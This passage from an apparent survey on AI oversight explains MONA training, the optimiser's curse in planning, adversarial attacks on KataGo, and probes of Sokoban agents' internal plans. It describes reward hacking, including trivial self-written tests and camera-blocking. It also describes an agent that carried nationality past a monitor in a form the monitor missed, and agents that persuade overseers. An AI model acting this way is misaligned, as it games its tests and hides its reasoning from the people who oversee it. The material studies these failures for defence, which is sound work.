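A short-sighted objective can still produce a capable agent. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert from every state, so an optimal expert yields an optimal agent. At each step the agent picks the best action on the assumption that the expert will take over, and these improvements add up. But performance in this proof means the reward the designer wrote down, so if the approval were the exact value of the next state under a policy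 that carries out the best hack, the same proof would show that MONA produces the hack.

### What each agent has an incentive to control

The main theorem concerns which quantities an agent could benefit from influencing. It uses a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what affects what. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that training maximises for that action.

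In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action affects its immediate result, every later state, and, through those states, every later reward. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all of these, including which tests will exist when it moves the orders. MONA trains each action only on the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The action still affects later states, but its training signal doesn't depend on them.

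The theorem leaves one incentive in place, which is to influence the approval itself, for example by persuading a human rater that an action will turn out well. The theorem also assumes that the diagram is correct. If the approval depends on a later state, the diagram needs another arrow, and the agent again has an incentive to control that state.

An agent with no incentive to hack may still behave badly. If the first step of a hack happens to look useful, the agent may learn it for that reason and exploit it later. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks, but they can't rule it out.

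### Writing tests and then code

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for a problem, and a second language model scored them on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Gemini then wrote a program, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed. The researchers told Gemini to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

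The ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same rewards. The ordinary agent learned to write trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote a program that returned its input unchanged and repeated the same test ten times, using an already sorted list. It had a high measured reward but did badly on thorough tests it had not seen. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but did much better on the hidden tests. The plots show ten training runs for each method.

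An invented example shows why the same rewards can have opposite effects. Suppose the scorer gives trivial tests 0.90 and thorough tests 0.95, and test scores have a tenth of the weight of code scores, as in the experiment. The program passes all the trivial tests but only 70 percent of the thorough ones. Ordinary training favors trivial tests, which lead to a total of 0.09 + 1.00 = 1.09, over thorough tests, which lead to 0.095 + 0.70 = 0.795. For the first step, MONA compares only 0.09 with 0.095, so it slightly favors thorough tests.

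That margin matters because, if the scorer rated both kinds of test equally, MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer either. Filan (2025) raised this in an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. Lindner replied that the scorer, although told to judge correctness, probably also gave higher ratings to more comprehensive tests, and that human overseers would have a similar rough sense of quality. He added that the team had not run the experiment with a reward for correctness alone. The result therefore depends partly on the scorer rating good tests higher without being told to, or on the model's own tendencies.

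### Loan decisions under a monitor

The second experiment used the same model to review invented loan applications. In the first step, the agent summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. In the second, the agent accepted or rejected the applicant after seeing only its summary. Nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. The agent received +1 for the rewarded decision and −1 for the other, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

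The ordinary agent scored above that limit, while the monitor reported almost nothing for either agent. To find out why, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, so the decision that would earn the reward stayed the same. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not. The ordinary agent had learned to carry nationality from the first step to the second in a form the monitor missed. The MONA agent reached about the best score possible without using nationality. The researchers ran the training five times for each method.

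An accident in one experiment suggests that the penalty did not teach the agent to hide the information. The researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still used nationality without mentioning it. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. An overseer therefore can't assume that an agent's written reasoning is complete just because nobody trained the agent against a monitor.

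Both experiments have only two steps per run, and the model is now old. In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the agents never settled into it, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents it.

### A camera that the agent can block

The third experiment allowed longer runs in a much simpler world. An agent on a four-by-four grid pushes boxes into a hole. It gets 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, with a limit of 50 steps. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then put both boxes in the hole. The designer values the first box at 1 and the second at −1, but the agent never sees these values.

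The step counts in this table are illustrative:

| Behaviour | Steps | Measured reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push one box into the hole | 10 | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Block the camera and push in both | 20 | 2 − 0.20 = 1.80 | 1 − 1 − 0.20 = −0.20 |

An agent that maximises the total measured reward blocks the camera. The MONA paper calculated the approval from a policy that solves the task as intended. Suppose the agent is ten steps from finishing properly. A step towards the goal leaves nine steps and a forecast of 0.91, while a step towards blocking the camera leaves eleven and a forecast of 0.89. An agent trained on these forecasts takes the step towards the goal, even if the overseer has never thought of blocking the camera.

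The researchers then varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps over which training counts rewards. MONA uses a horizon of 1, and a horizon covering the whole run gives ordinary reinforcement learning. With an accurate forecast, the agent trained with a horizon of 1 did the task as intended, and agents trained with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. In the illustrative case, training without a forecast needs a horizon of 10 to count the reward for one box, and about 20 to count the full gain from the hack.

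They also added random noise to the forecast. In the illustration, the right step scores only 0.02 higher than the wrong one, while one of the noise levels tested had a standard deviation of 0.9, 45 times as much. Agents with very noisy forecasts needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even when the noise was large, at least one horizon gave good performance without hacking, but agents with a very noisy forecast hacked more than agents with no forecast.

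The longest safe horizon depends on how many steps the hack takes. When the researchers changed the grid so that the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, they could use longer horizons without causing hacking. Overseers of a real agent won't know the length of its shortest hack, so they have to choose a cautious horizon.

The contrast between the two methods also held for neural networks, over ten training runs each. The researchers then started MONA training with a network that always blocked the camera, and the network learned to do the task properly. This rules out the explanation that MONA works only because its agents never discover the hack.

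### When roll-outs supply the forecast

Roll-outs seem a natural source of approval, since their final scores could serve as the forecast. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loan task. A frozen model, which no longer learned, read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the summary's approval. Training was still short-sighted because the agent got no credit for its own later decisions.

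The hacking returned. The score fell again when the researchers changed the applicants' nationality, which showed that the decisions depended on nationality. Although the frozen model couldn't learn to cooperate with the agent, the agent could still learn which summaries steered the frozen model towards the rewarded decision. The approval therefore still rewarded the agent for outcomes, even though the training objective no longer included the outcome reward directly.

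This is a serious problem for the usual way of making step scores more accurate. Suppose the shop's overseers use roll-outs to judge whether the agent should include the order count in its tests. With the count, 70 percent of roll-outs pass all the tests. Without it, 95 percent do, because roll-outs that delete the orders now pass too. With 800 roll-outs from each state, the standard error of the difference is less than 0.02, so the label is precise, but it rewards leaving the count out. An overseer asked whether leaving out the count helps the shop would probably say no, even without foreseeing that the agent might delete the orders.

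If the outcome check were sound, roll-outs would not do this harm, but ordinary training would not reward the hack either. The conflict therefore arises exactly where overseers have most reason to use MONA. It affects many of the step scores described earlier, including Setlur and colleagues' prover advantages and Xi and colleagues' temporal-difference labels, because both derive from final outcomes. Training on such scores may lose MONA's protection even if the agent is trained one step at a time. In the limiting case where the approval equals the agent's own expected later reward, $r^I + r^A$ is the action-value, and the method is ordinary reinforcement learning.

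Farquhar and colleagues list six sources of approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| Source of the forecast | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rejects plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | Rejects plans whose use the overseer can't see |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | May foresee a hack's reward without revealing that it is a hack |
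| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack unawares |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| The real later results | Is the same as ordinary training |

They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, and their main experiments used it. Overseers could still test a forecast with roll-outs, judging the outcomes by a stricter check than the one used in training. But repeatedly adjusting the forecast until it matches the outcomes would gradually bring the outcomes back into training.

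A later extension, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), tested whether a learned model can supply the approval. Heath first confirmed the original finding from the gridworld results that Google DeepMind had released. In those results, the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5 percent of runs, while the MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. Heath then replaced the exact forecast with two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

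The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 percent of runs. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had a single training run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. A fair comparison would need an ordinary agent trained for the same number of steps, which might not hack either. The second classifier also needs examples already identified as hacks, whereas MONA is supposed to work when overseers can't recognise hacks.

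### Objections and replies

MONA's most obvious drawback is reduced capability. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game that included move 37, which at first looked like a mistake to experts. Farquhar and colleagues say a MONA agent would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because people didn't foresee its value. They advised against using MONA for the systems of 2025, whose hacks they thought developers could still detect and correct.

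The loss may be smaller than it seems, because judging a plan is easier than inventing it. Lindner told Filan that he often recognises a good research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of himself. Filan argued that even move 37 is a doubtful example, since Lee and the commentators took it seriously once they saw it. He proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's value estimates and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. That experiment would measure the loss, which the existing ones can't do because the reward they measure is wrong by design.

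MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming experiment, the agent could write a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Lindner said this sometimes happened, more often under ordinary training, and that a penalty for long programs reduced it. He and his colleagues argue that overseers can detect such tricks more easily within one step than across many. That is plausible only if the steps are small enough to judge. A capable agent can do a lot of damage in one step, and shorter steps leave more of the planning to the overseer.

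A more difficult case is an overseer who can be persuaded or who foresees only part of what will happen. Filan observed that an overseer who doesn't foresee a hack's reward won't approve its first step, and neither will one who understands the whole plan. The danger is an overseer who foresees the good result but not the bad means. Suppose the shop's agent proposes handing the migration to another program that will do whatever makes the tests pass. The overseer can correctly predict that the tests will pass, and approve, without predicting that the program will delete orders. Lindner thought this case less likely than the other two, but agreed that a prediction market could produce it. None of these experiments measured how often human overseers make this mistake, because language models or calculated values supplied the approval in all of them.

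Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that short-sighted training doesn't necessarily produce a short-sighted agent. A language model may already have long-term aims from earlier training, or from a character that its developers gave it, and may pursue them even if the current training doesn't reward them. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and claim only that MONA removes one incentive. It is encouraging that their network unlearned camera-blocking, but it was small and couldn't reason about its own training. A more capable agent might behave well at first to keep its approval high, then hack later.

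Ngo also argued that even the overseer's approval can reward a long-term hack. In his example, which Filan put to Lindner, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer approves after imagining the finished book selling well, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. Lindner conceded that a policy that exploits such errors could be the best one under MONA's objective, but said that training is unlikely to find it because training improves a policy through small changes, each of which has to gain approval. Filan answered with a far-fetched story in which an AI makes chemicals and each slightly more intoxicating product wins slightly more approval, so small changes do lead to the hack. Lindner did not object to the logic, and said that in this story the expected outcome was leaking into the approval.

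## Searching over plans with a learned value estimate

An agent can also use an estimate without learning from it. Before it acts, it generates several candidate plans, scores where each would lead, and starts on the highest-scoring one. The harm this does depends on how many plans the agent compares and which plans the estimate misjudges most.

### How a planner uses the estimate

Predicting a plan all the way to the end of a task is usually too expensive, so a planner predicts a few steps and lets a value estimate stand in for the rest. A common score for a plan $\tau$ of $N$ steps is

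$$\hat{V}(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\,\hat{r}_t + \gamma^N\,\hat{V}(s_N)$$

where $\hat{r}_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$ and $\hat{V}(s_N)$ is the estimated value of the state that the plan reaches. In the shop, the only reward comes at the end, so the score of an unfinished plan is simply the value estimate. Many robot controllers carry out only the first action of the winning plan, then observe the result and plan again.

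Tree search builds its candidates one step at a time. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how MuZero does it. A network first turns the agent's recent observations into a list of numbers that represents the current state. Each simulation then starts from that state and follows the actions with the highest selection score, which in simplified form is

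$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value found so far, $P$ is the probability that the policy gives the action, $N$ counts earlier visits, and $c$ sets the weight of exploration. When a simulation reaches an action the search has not tried, the learned model predicts the next state, and the network estimates that state's value. The search includes this value in the average for every action on the path. If an action has averaged 0.6 over three simulations and the fourth ends in a state valued at 0.2, its average falls to 0.5. After a fixed number of simulations, the agent usually takes the action it visited most. No simulation plays the game to the end, so the quality of the choice depends on the accuracy of the network's predictions.

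A language-model agent can search more simply by writing $n$ proposals and carrying out the one with the best score, a method called best-of-$n$. The shop's agent might propose converting the garbled letters, copying the 300 orders again or deleting them. Either the agent or a separate scorer can rank the proposals. *Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) tested a version in which a GPT-4 agent wrote five strategies and chose one itself. It bought a fully suitable product in 30 of 100 simulated shopping tasks, compared with 27 for an agent that wrote only one strategy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

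### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a planner compares $n$ plans. Plan $i$ has a true value $v_i$ and an estimate $\hat{v}_i = v_i + e_i$, and the error $e_i$ is zero on average, so no single estimate is biased. The highest estimate is never lower than any particular one, and the same is therefore true of its expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \hat{v}_i\right] \ge \max_i \mathbb{E}[\hat{v}_i] = \max_i v_i$$

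The plan that wins, $i^*$, can't be worth more than the best plan available, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{v}_{i^*} - v_{i^*}\right] \ge 0$$

On average, then, the chosen plan turns out no better than its estimate, and normally worse. Murphy credits the name "optimiser's curse" to Smith and Winkler, who described it in 2006. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) connects the curse with older work on auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

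If every plan has a 0.5 chance of success and the errors in the estimates are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will average about 0.65 among 10 plans, 0.75 among 100 and 0.89 among 10,000. Choosing the plan with the highest estimate does no harm here, because all the plans are equally good. But an overseer who reads 0.89 will expect about nine successes in ten when the plans succeed about five times in ten, and an alarm set to go off below 0.7 will usually not go off.

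If the plans do differ in true value, choosing the highest estimate still helps, as long as the errors are equally large for all of them. Suppose the true values vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The winner among 100 plans then has an average estimate of 0.78 and an average true value of 0.56. Among 10,000 plans, these averages rise to 0.93 and 0.59. An overseer who knows the standard deviations of the true values and the errors can correct the estimate by shrinking the winner's lead over the average plan to a fifth of its size, since $0.05^2/(0.05^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.2$.

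The curse causes bad choices when one group of options gives the planner more chances to overestimate. In Murphy's example, one action ends the run with a reward of 0, and another leads to a state with many further actions, whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent has tried ten of these further actions once each, the highest of the ten rewards will be about 1.4 on average, so the agent tends to prefer the worse branch.

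Larger errors on unfamiliar plans have a stronger effect. Suppose 90% of plans resemble those the estimator learned from. These plans have a true value of 0.6, and the estimator's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.05. The other 10% are unfamiliar and have a true value of 0.4, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Plans compared | Winner's average estimate | Chance that the winner is unfamiliar | Winner's average true value |
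|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 9% | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 42% | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 97% | 0.41 |

As the planner searches more widely, the estimated value of the plan it chooses rises and the plan's true value falls. Training on an estimate can produce the same divergence over many updates, but search produces it in a single decision, without further learning.

A model can be accurate on average and still lead an optimiser to a bad choice. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate and calibrated, the data come from random assignment, and separate data are used to check the result. The optimiser must choose a setting between 0 and 1, where the best setting is $t_0$. It chooses one whose true outcome is zero but whose predicted outcome is $(1+t_0)/2$ times the best possible outcome, or 95 percent of it when $t_0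 = 0.9$. Checking on separate data removes the effect of random noise, but it can't reveal an error in a region that the data hardly cover.

### When more search makes the agent worse

Hamrick and colleagues saw such a decline in an early study of MuZero. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man and tested them in new ones. With the learned model, the agents' rewards rose slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the true simulator instead, rewards rose further but also began to fall at 3,125 simulations. Prediction errors that build up over long plans can explain the drop with the learned model. The simulator makes no such errors, so the later decline suggests faults in the value estimate and the policy.

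Hamrick and colleagues also replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries actions in order without favouring those the policy prefers. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one, and the agent then takes the action with the highest estimated value. Breadth-first search did substantially worse than the policy alone, even with the true simulator. They suggest that the value estimate has larger errors for actions the policy rarely takes, which would make these actions like the unfamiliar plans in the table. Ordinary tree search is less affected because the policy steers it towards familiar actions.

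Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue more generally that an accurate model doesn't guarantee useful search. They begin with a case where both the model and the value function are perfect. An agent has to move along a chain of states. In each state, one of $A$ actions moves it forward and all the others trap it for good in a state worth nothing. A random search samples $m$ plans of $n$ actions and keeps the best. The probability that at least one of them avoids the trap is

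$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m$$

With 10 actions and 1,000 sampled plans, the chance of finding a plan with nonzero value is about 63% for three-step plans but only about one in ten million for ten-step plans. With ten-step plans, the search almost always finds only plans with a value of zero and has no basis for choosing among them. The agent could have avoided the problem by comparing the values of its ten possible next actions, since only one leads to a state with nonzero value. Practical planners use the policy to suggest plans, which makes the problem less severe, but many still look only about three steps ahead.

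The rest of the paper, which deals with learned models and values, compares two methods for controlling simulated robots: TD-MPC2, which normally searches, and MR.Q, which learns a similar model but normally acts without search. Chang and colleagues gave both the same search procedure. On a task where a humanoid must stand up, MR.Q's value predictions were off by about 4 points and TD-MPC2's by about 41. Yet search lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234. Search made MR.Q worse on 16 of 17 tasks. It helped TD-MPC2 on most tasks but harmed it on five.

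They attribute the harm to the way value functions learn. Both methods train the value function towards the target

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

where $\pi$ is the policy network and $s'$ is the next state. If search chooses the agent's actions, the data show what followed those actions, but the target asks what the policy's action would be worth in $s'$. The agent may never take that action there, so nothing corrects an estimate that is too high, and the error spreads to earlier states. Using search to compute the targets would remove the mismatch, but it would take a separate search for each of the 256 examples in a training batch.

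Measurements of the learned values fit this explanation. Adding search to MR.Q led to overestimation in nearly every environment, and search improved performance only in the environment where overestimation was lowest. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its estimates were still much too high on the tasks where search hurt its performance.

The remedy, MRS.Q, trains ten value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates in the target:

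$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i \le 10} Q_i(s', \pi(s'))$$

It also uses the lowest estimate to score the end of each candidate plan and plans only three steps ahead. The table gives average scores over ten training runs per task. Each column has its own scale, and higher scores are better.

| Method | Gym robots | DeepMind Control | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
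| MR.Q without search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q clearly outperforms MR.Q with unmodified search on all four benchmarks, and on three of them the margin is wide even after allowing for uncertainty. The comparison with MR.Q without search is more mixed. MRS.Q does much better on humanoids with hands, but the difference on the Gym robots is too small to distinguish from chance, and it does slightly worse on DeepMind Control, where rewards are frequent and runs don't end early.

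Using two value functions instead of ten lowered the score by 0.63 on the Gym robots and by 0.40 on humanoids with hands. Keeping all ten but averaging them when scoring plans reduced the scores by 0.33 and 0.19, so taking the lowest estimate helps during search as well as training. Adding the lowest-of-ten rule to TD-MPC2 raised scores by only 0.02 to 0.11. Chang and colleagues conclude that reducing overestimation matters more than improving accuracy. Their experiments show that accuracy alone is not enough, but they don't vary accuracy and overestimation separately, so it is less certain which matters more. All the tests used simulated robots, and running ten value functions with search takes considerably more computation than MR.Q alone.

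### A confident mistake in Go

In a game, an opponent can look for the planner's errors and lead it into them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, a Go program that combines tree search with a learned policy and value estimate. They let KataGo examine 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games, even though amateurs can beat it.

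The adversary wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is typically above 99 percent. The estimate often collapses just one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones. Anyone monitoring the game through this estimate would have had no useful warning.

More search helped but did not solve the problem. KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games when it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. A deeper search can reach the capture, but any line that stops before it still ends in a position that the network misjudges. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 percent of games, without help from a computer.

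KataGo's developer offers an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later work on the problem. KataGo learns by playing itself, and ring-shaped groups are rare in those games, so the network has too few examples to learn to judge them. There are also many possible variations, and an adversary needs to find only one that the network gets wrong.

The first repair started a small share of KataGo's training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 percent of games against KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two other defences and retested this one after KataGo had trained on many more of these positions. For each defence, they trained a new adversary against the repaired program, which examined 65,536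 positions per move.

| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions with rings | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 42% |
| A vision transformer in place of the usual convolutional network | 78% |

The adversary in the second row took only 26 percent as much computation to train as the program it beat. The transformer, a different type of network, is also vulnerable, so the convolutional design alone is unlikely to cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is training only on games that a program plays against itself.

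The defences did make attacks harder. Another adversary, trained against the program from the nine rounds, won 81 percent of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it examined 4,096. An attack that no longer changes is easy to defend against, so success against a known adversary is weak evidence that the vulnerability is gone. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining the two designs significantly reduced an existing adversary's 70 percent average success rate, but a newly trained adversary might do better.

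### Estimates that a person can read

A single number tells an overseer nothing about why a plan might fail. Hong and colleagues' method, PNLC, instead gives the agent a short list of possible results, each with an estimated likelihood. They train a small network on earlier runs to estimate

$$Q(s, a, g)$$

the likelihood that the agent will reach outcome $g$ if it follows strategy $a$ in state $s$. The training outcomes are later states from the same runs. A language model summarises the states and converts the text into numbers, so the network needs only two hidden layers.

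When the agent has to act, it proposes a strategy, and a language model writes two good and two bad results that might follow. The network estimates the likelihood of each, and the agent may revise its strategy once. In one example, the agent is trying to persuade a sceptical person to donate to a charity and plans to talk about the charity's achievements. The network estimates a likelihood of 0.11 that the person becomes interested and 0.58 that they remain unconvinced and don't donate. The agent then decides to address the person's doubts with financial reports and outside endorsements.

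Over 100 test runs per task, the shopping agent succeeded 48 percent of the time, the same as the best tree-search method, but took about 5 seconds per decision instead of 46. In Avalon, a game of hidden roles, PNLC won 47 percent of games, compared with 42 percent for the best search method, a difference that could be due to chance. Simulated donors gave an average of $0.87, compared with $0.78.

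The written outcomes seem to matter. When Hong and colleagues gave the agent a single likelihood of success instead, its success rate in shopping fell from 48 to 27 percent, no better than an agent without a value estimate. The version that chose among five strategies instead of revising one reached the 30 percent mentioned earlier. The comparisons with other methods are harder to interpret because some of those methods used smaller language models.

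These experiments measured whether the estimates help an agent, not whether they help a person supervise one. Hong and colleagues also don't report whether outcomes given a likelihood of 0.58 occur about 58 percent of the time. For the shop, a useful list might give a likelihood of 0.95 that all twenty tests pass and 0.80 that some orders are missing afterwards. A person could see at once that the plan is bad, despite its high likelihood of passing the tests. But this works only if the language model includes missing orders in the list. If it lists only results that the tests would detect, the overseer gets a readable estimate that omits the same problems the tests miss.

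### Choosing a remedy

Taking the lowest of several estimates works best when the estimators disagree about unfamiliar plans. Suppose ten estimators with independent errors score the familiar and unfamiliar plans from the earlier table. The lowest of the ten scores averages 0.52 for a familiar plan and 0.09 for an unfamiliar one. Even among 1,000 plans, the best unfamiliar plan would score about 0.35 and the best familiar one about 0.60, so the planner would almost always choose a familiar plan.

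Averaging ten independent estimates gives less protection than taking the lowest. It reduces random errors by a factor of about three, but the errors remain larger for unfamiliar plans, and a wide enough search can still find them. Neither method helps much if all the estimators make the same mistake, as Choudhury's step scorers did when their scores rose together. Taking the lowest score also rejects some good plans. The lowest of ten scores for an unfamiliar plan worth 0.8 would average only 0.49, so the plan would usually lose to a familiar one worth 0.6. Because the lowest score is deliberately too low, overseers shouldn't read it as a probability of success.

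Overseers can limit the search without extra estimators. A planner can compare fewer plans, look fewer steps ahead or stay close to actions that its policy already favours. In the earlier table, comparing 10 plans instead of 1,000 raises the chosen plan's true value from 0.41 to 0.58. However, a limited search may miss a better plan. A limit that is safe in one setting may also be unsafe in another. In Hamrick and colleagues' mazes, the safe number of simulations depended on whether the agent used a learned model or the true simulator. Overseers can set the limit with the selection test described earlier.

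An overseer can reserve human review for plans with unusually high scores. In the 1,000-plan example, about 90 percent of searches produce an unfamiliar plan that scores above 0.8, but only about 3 percent produce a familiar plan that scores that high. Sending every winner above 0.8 to a person would therefore catch most of the bad choices with few unnecessary reviews. The reviewer needs evidence other than the score, such as a trial of the plan on a copy of the shop's database.

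This rule works only if the bad plan's estimate looks unusual. KataGo's estimate of more than 99 percent would not, because the adversary otherwise appears to be a weak opponent. Overseers would also have to review cases where the situation is unfamiliar, or a random sample of cases, including those where the planner's confidence looks normal.

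## Reading the plan and value estimate inside the agent

An agent that plans inside its network produces no search tree for an overseer to inspect. The overseer has only the network's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute at each step. If overseers could interpret those numbers, they might learn what the agent is about to do and how likely it is to succeed, without relying on anything it writes.

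The best-studied case is a small network that plays Sokoban. The agent walks around a walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level becomes unsolvable. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

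### A network without a planner

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether an agent could learn to plan without a built-in planner. Their network, called a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), has no search procedure and no explicit model of the game. Its memory is laid out like the board. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. To update a square, a layer mostly combines numbers from that square and its neighbours. The network runs through its layers three times before each move and keeps its memory from one move to the next. It outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the current state's value.

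After a billion steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent solved 99 percent of test levels, while a network built to simulate future moves solved 84 percent. Guez and colleagues then made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels. With this extra time to compute, it solved about 5 percent more of them. A simpler recurrent network, without memory laid out like the board, did not improve with the extra time.

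They defined planning by behaviour, so these results were enough for their purposes. But an agent that had learned many rules of thumb might behave in much the same way, and the experiments don't show an overseer where in the agent to look for a plan.

### Predicting a move and causing it

Later researchers looked for the plan with linear probes. A probe takes the activations $g$ at one square and computes a score for each possible answer $k$:

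$$\text{score}_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The output is the answer with the highest score. Finished runs provide the correct answers for training, such as "the next box to leave this square goes down".

A probe can predict the agent's behaviour from information the agent doesn't use. Suppose a probe on the shop's agent predicts with high accuracy that it will delete the garbled orders. The probe may be detecting the agent's decision, or only a record that the orders are garbled, which often comes before a deletion. To tell these apart, an overseer can change the activations so that the probe's prediction changes, then check whether the agent acts differently.

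Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, did this with a DRC they had trained themselves. If $h$ stands for the activations and $p$ for the probe's weights for the desired direction, the smallest change that raises the probe's score to at least $\alpha$ is

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

They also set the scores of the other directions to zero.

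One of their probes predicted the direction in which a box would next leave each square, and another did the same for the agent. Both predicted well, with F1 scores of 86 out of 100 for the box and 72 for the agent. F1 combines how many predictions are right with how many real moves the probe finds. The box probe found at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The agent probe is good for anticipating moves but almost useless for correcting them. When the researchers changed the activations to redirect the agent, it moved as intended in only 7 percent of cases, compared with 49 percent when they redirected a box.

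The 49 percent probably understates the box probe's influence, because many of the forced pushes would have trapped a box, and the network tended not to carry those out. The figure rose to 82 percent when the researchers counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. The corrections usually didn't last once the researchers stopped interfering, because the agent formed a better plan and followed that instead.

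### Walking in circles to gain time

The box probe also shows why standing still helps. The plan the probe reads becomes longer and more accurate over the first few steps of a level. The agent can solve some levels only with extra time. Without it, the agent pushes the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which can block the other boxes. Standing still for six steps raised the solve rate by 4.7 percent.

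The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step carries a penalty of 0.1 in this version of the game. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues call this pacing, and they have several kinds of evidence that it serves to give the agent more time to compute. Most circles begin within the first five steps of a level. At the start of a circle, the plan's F1 score averages 51, compared with 68 at similar moments in other runs, and it then improves about 60 percent faster per step. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then made the same moves as it had after circling, for at least 30 steps, in at least 60 percent of levels.

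Most of the external estimates described so far would be misleading when an agent paces. Boxes placed, distance to the targets and time used would all make the agent look stuck, and an alarm based on them might interrupt it while its plan was improving. An overseer who read the plan would see the improvement. However, a probe trained to recognise pacing directly reached an F1 score of only 31, compared with 13 for always answering yes, so the overseer would have to infer pacing from changes in the plan.

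### Growing a plan from both ends

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them guide its actions. They trained similar probes on another DRC and drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, which form routes from boxes to targets. Over successive moments, several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If a short route turns out to be blocked, the arrows change to show a longer one or lead the box to a different target.

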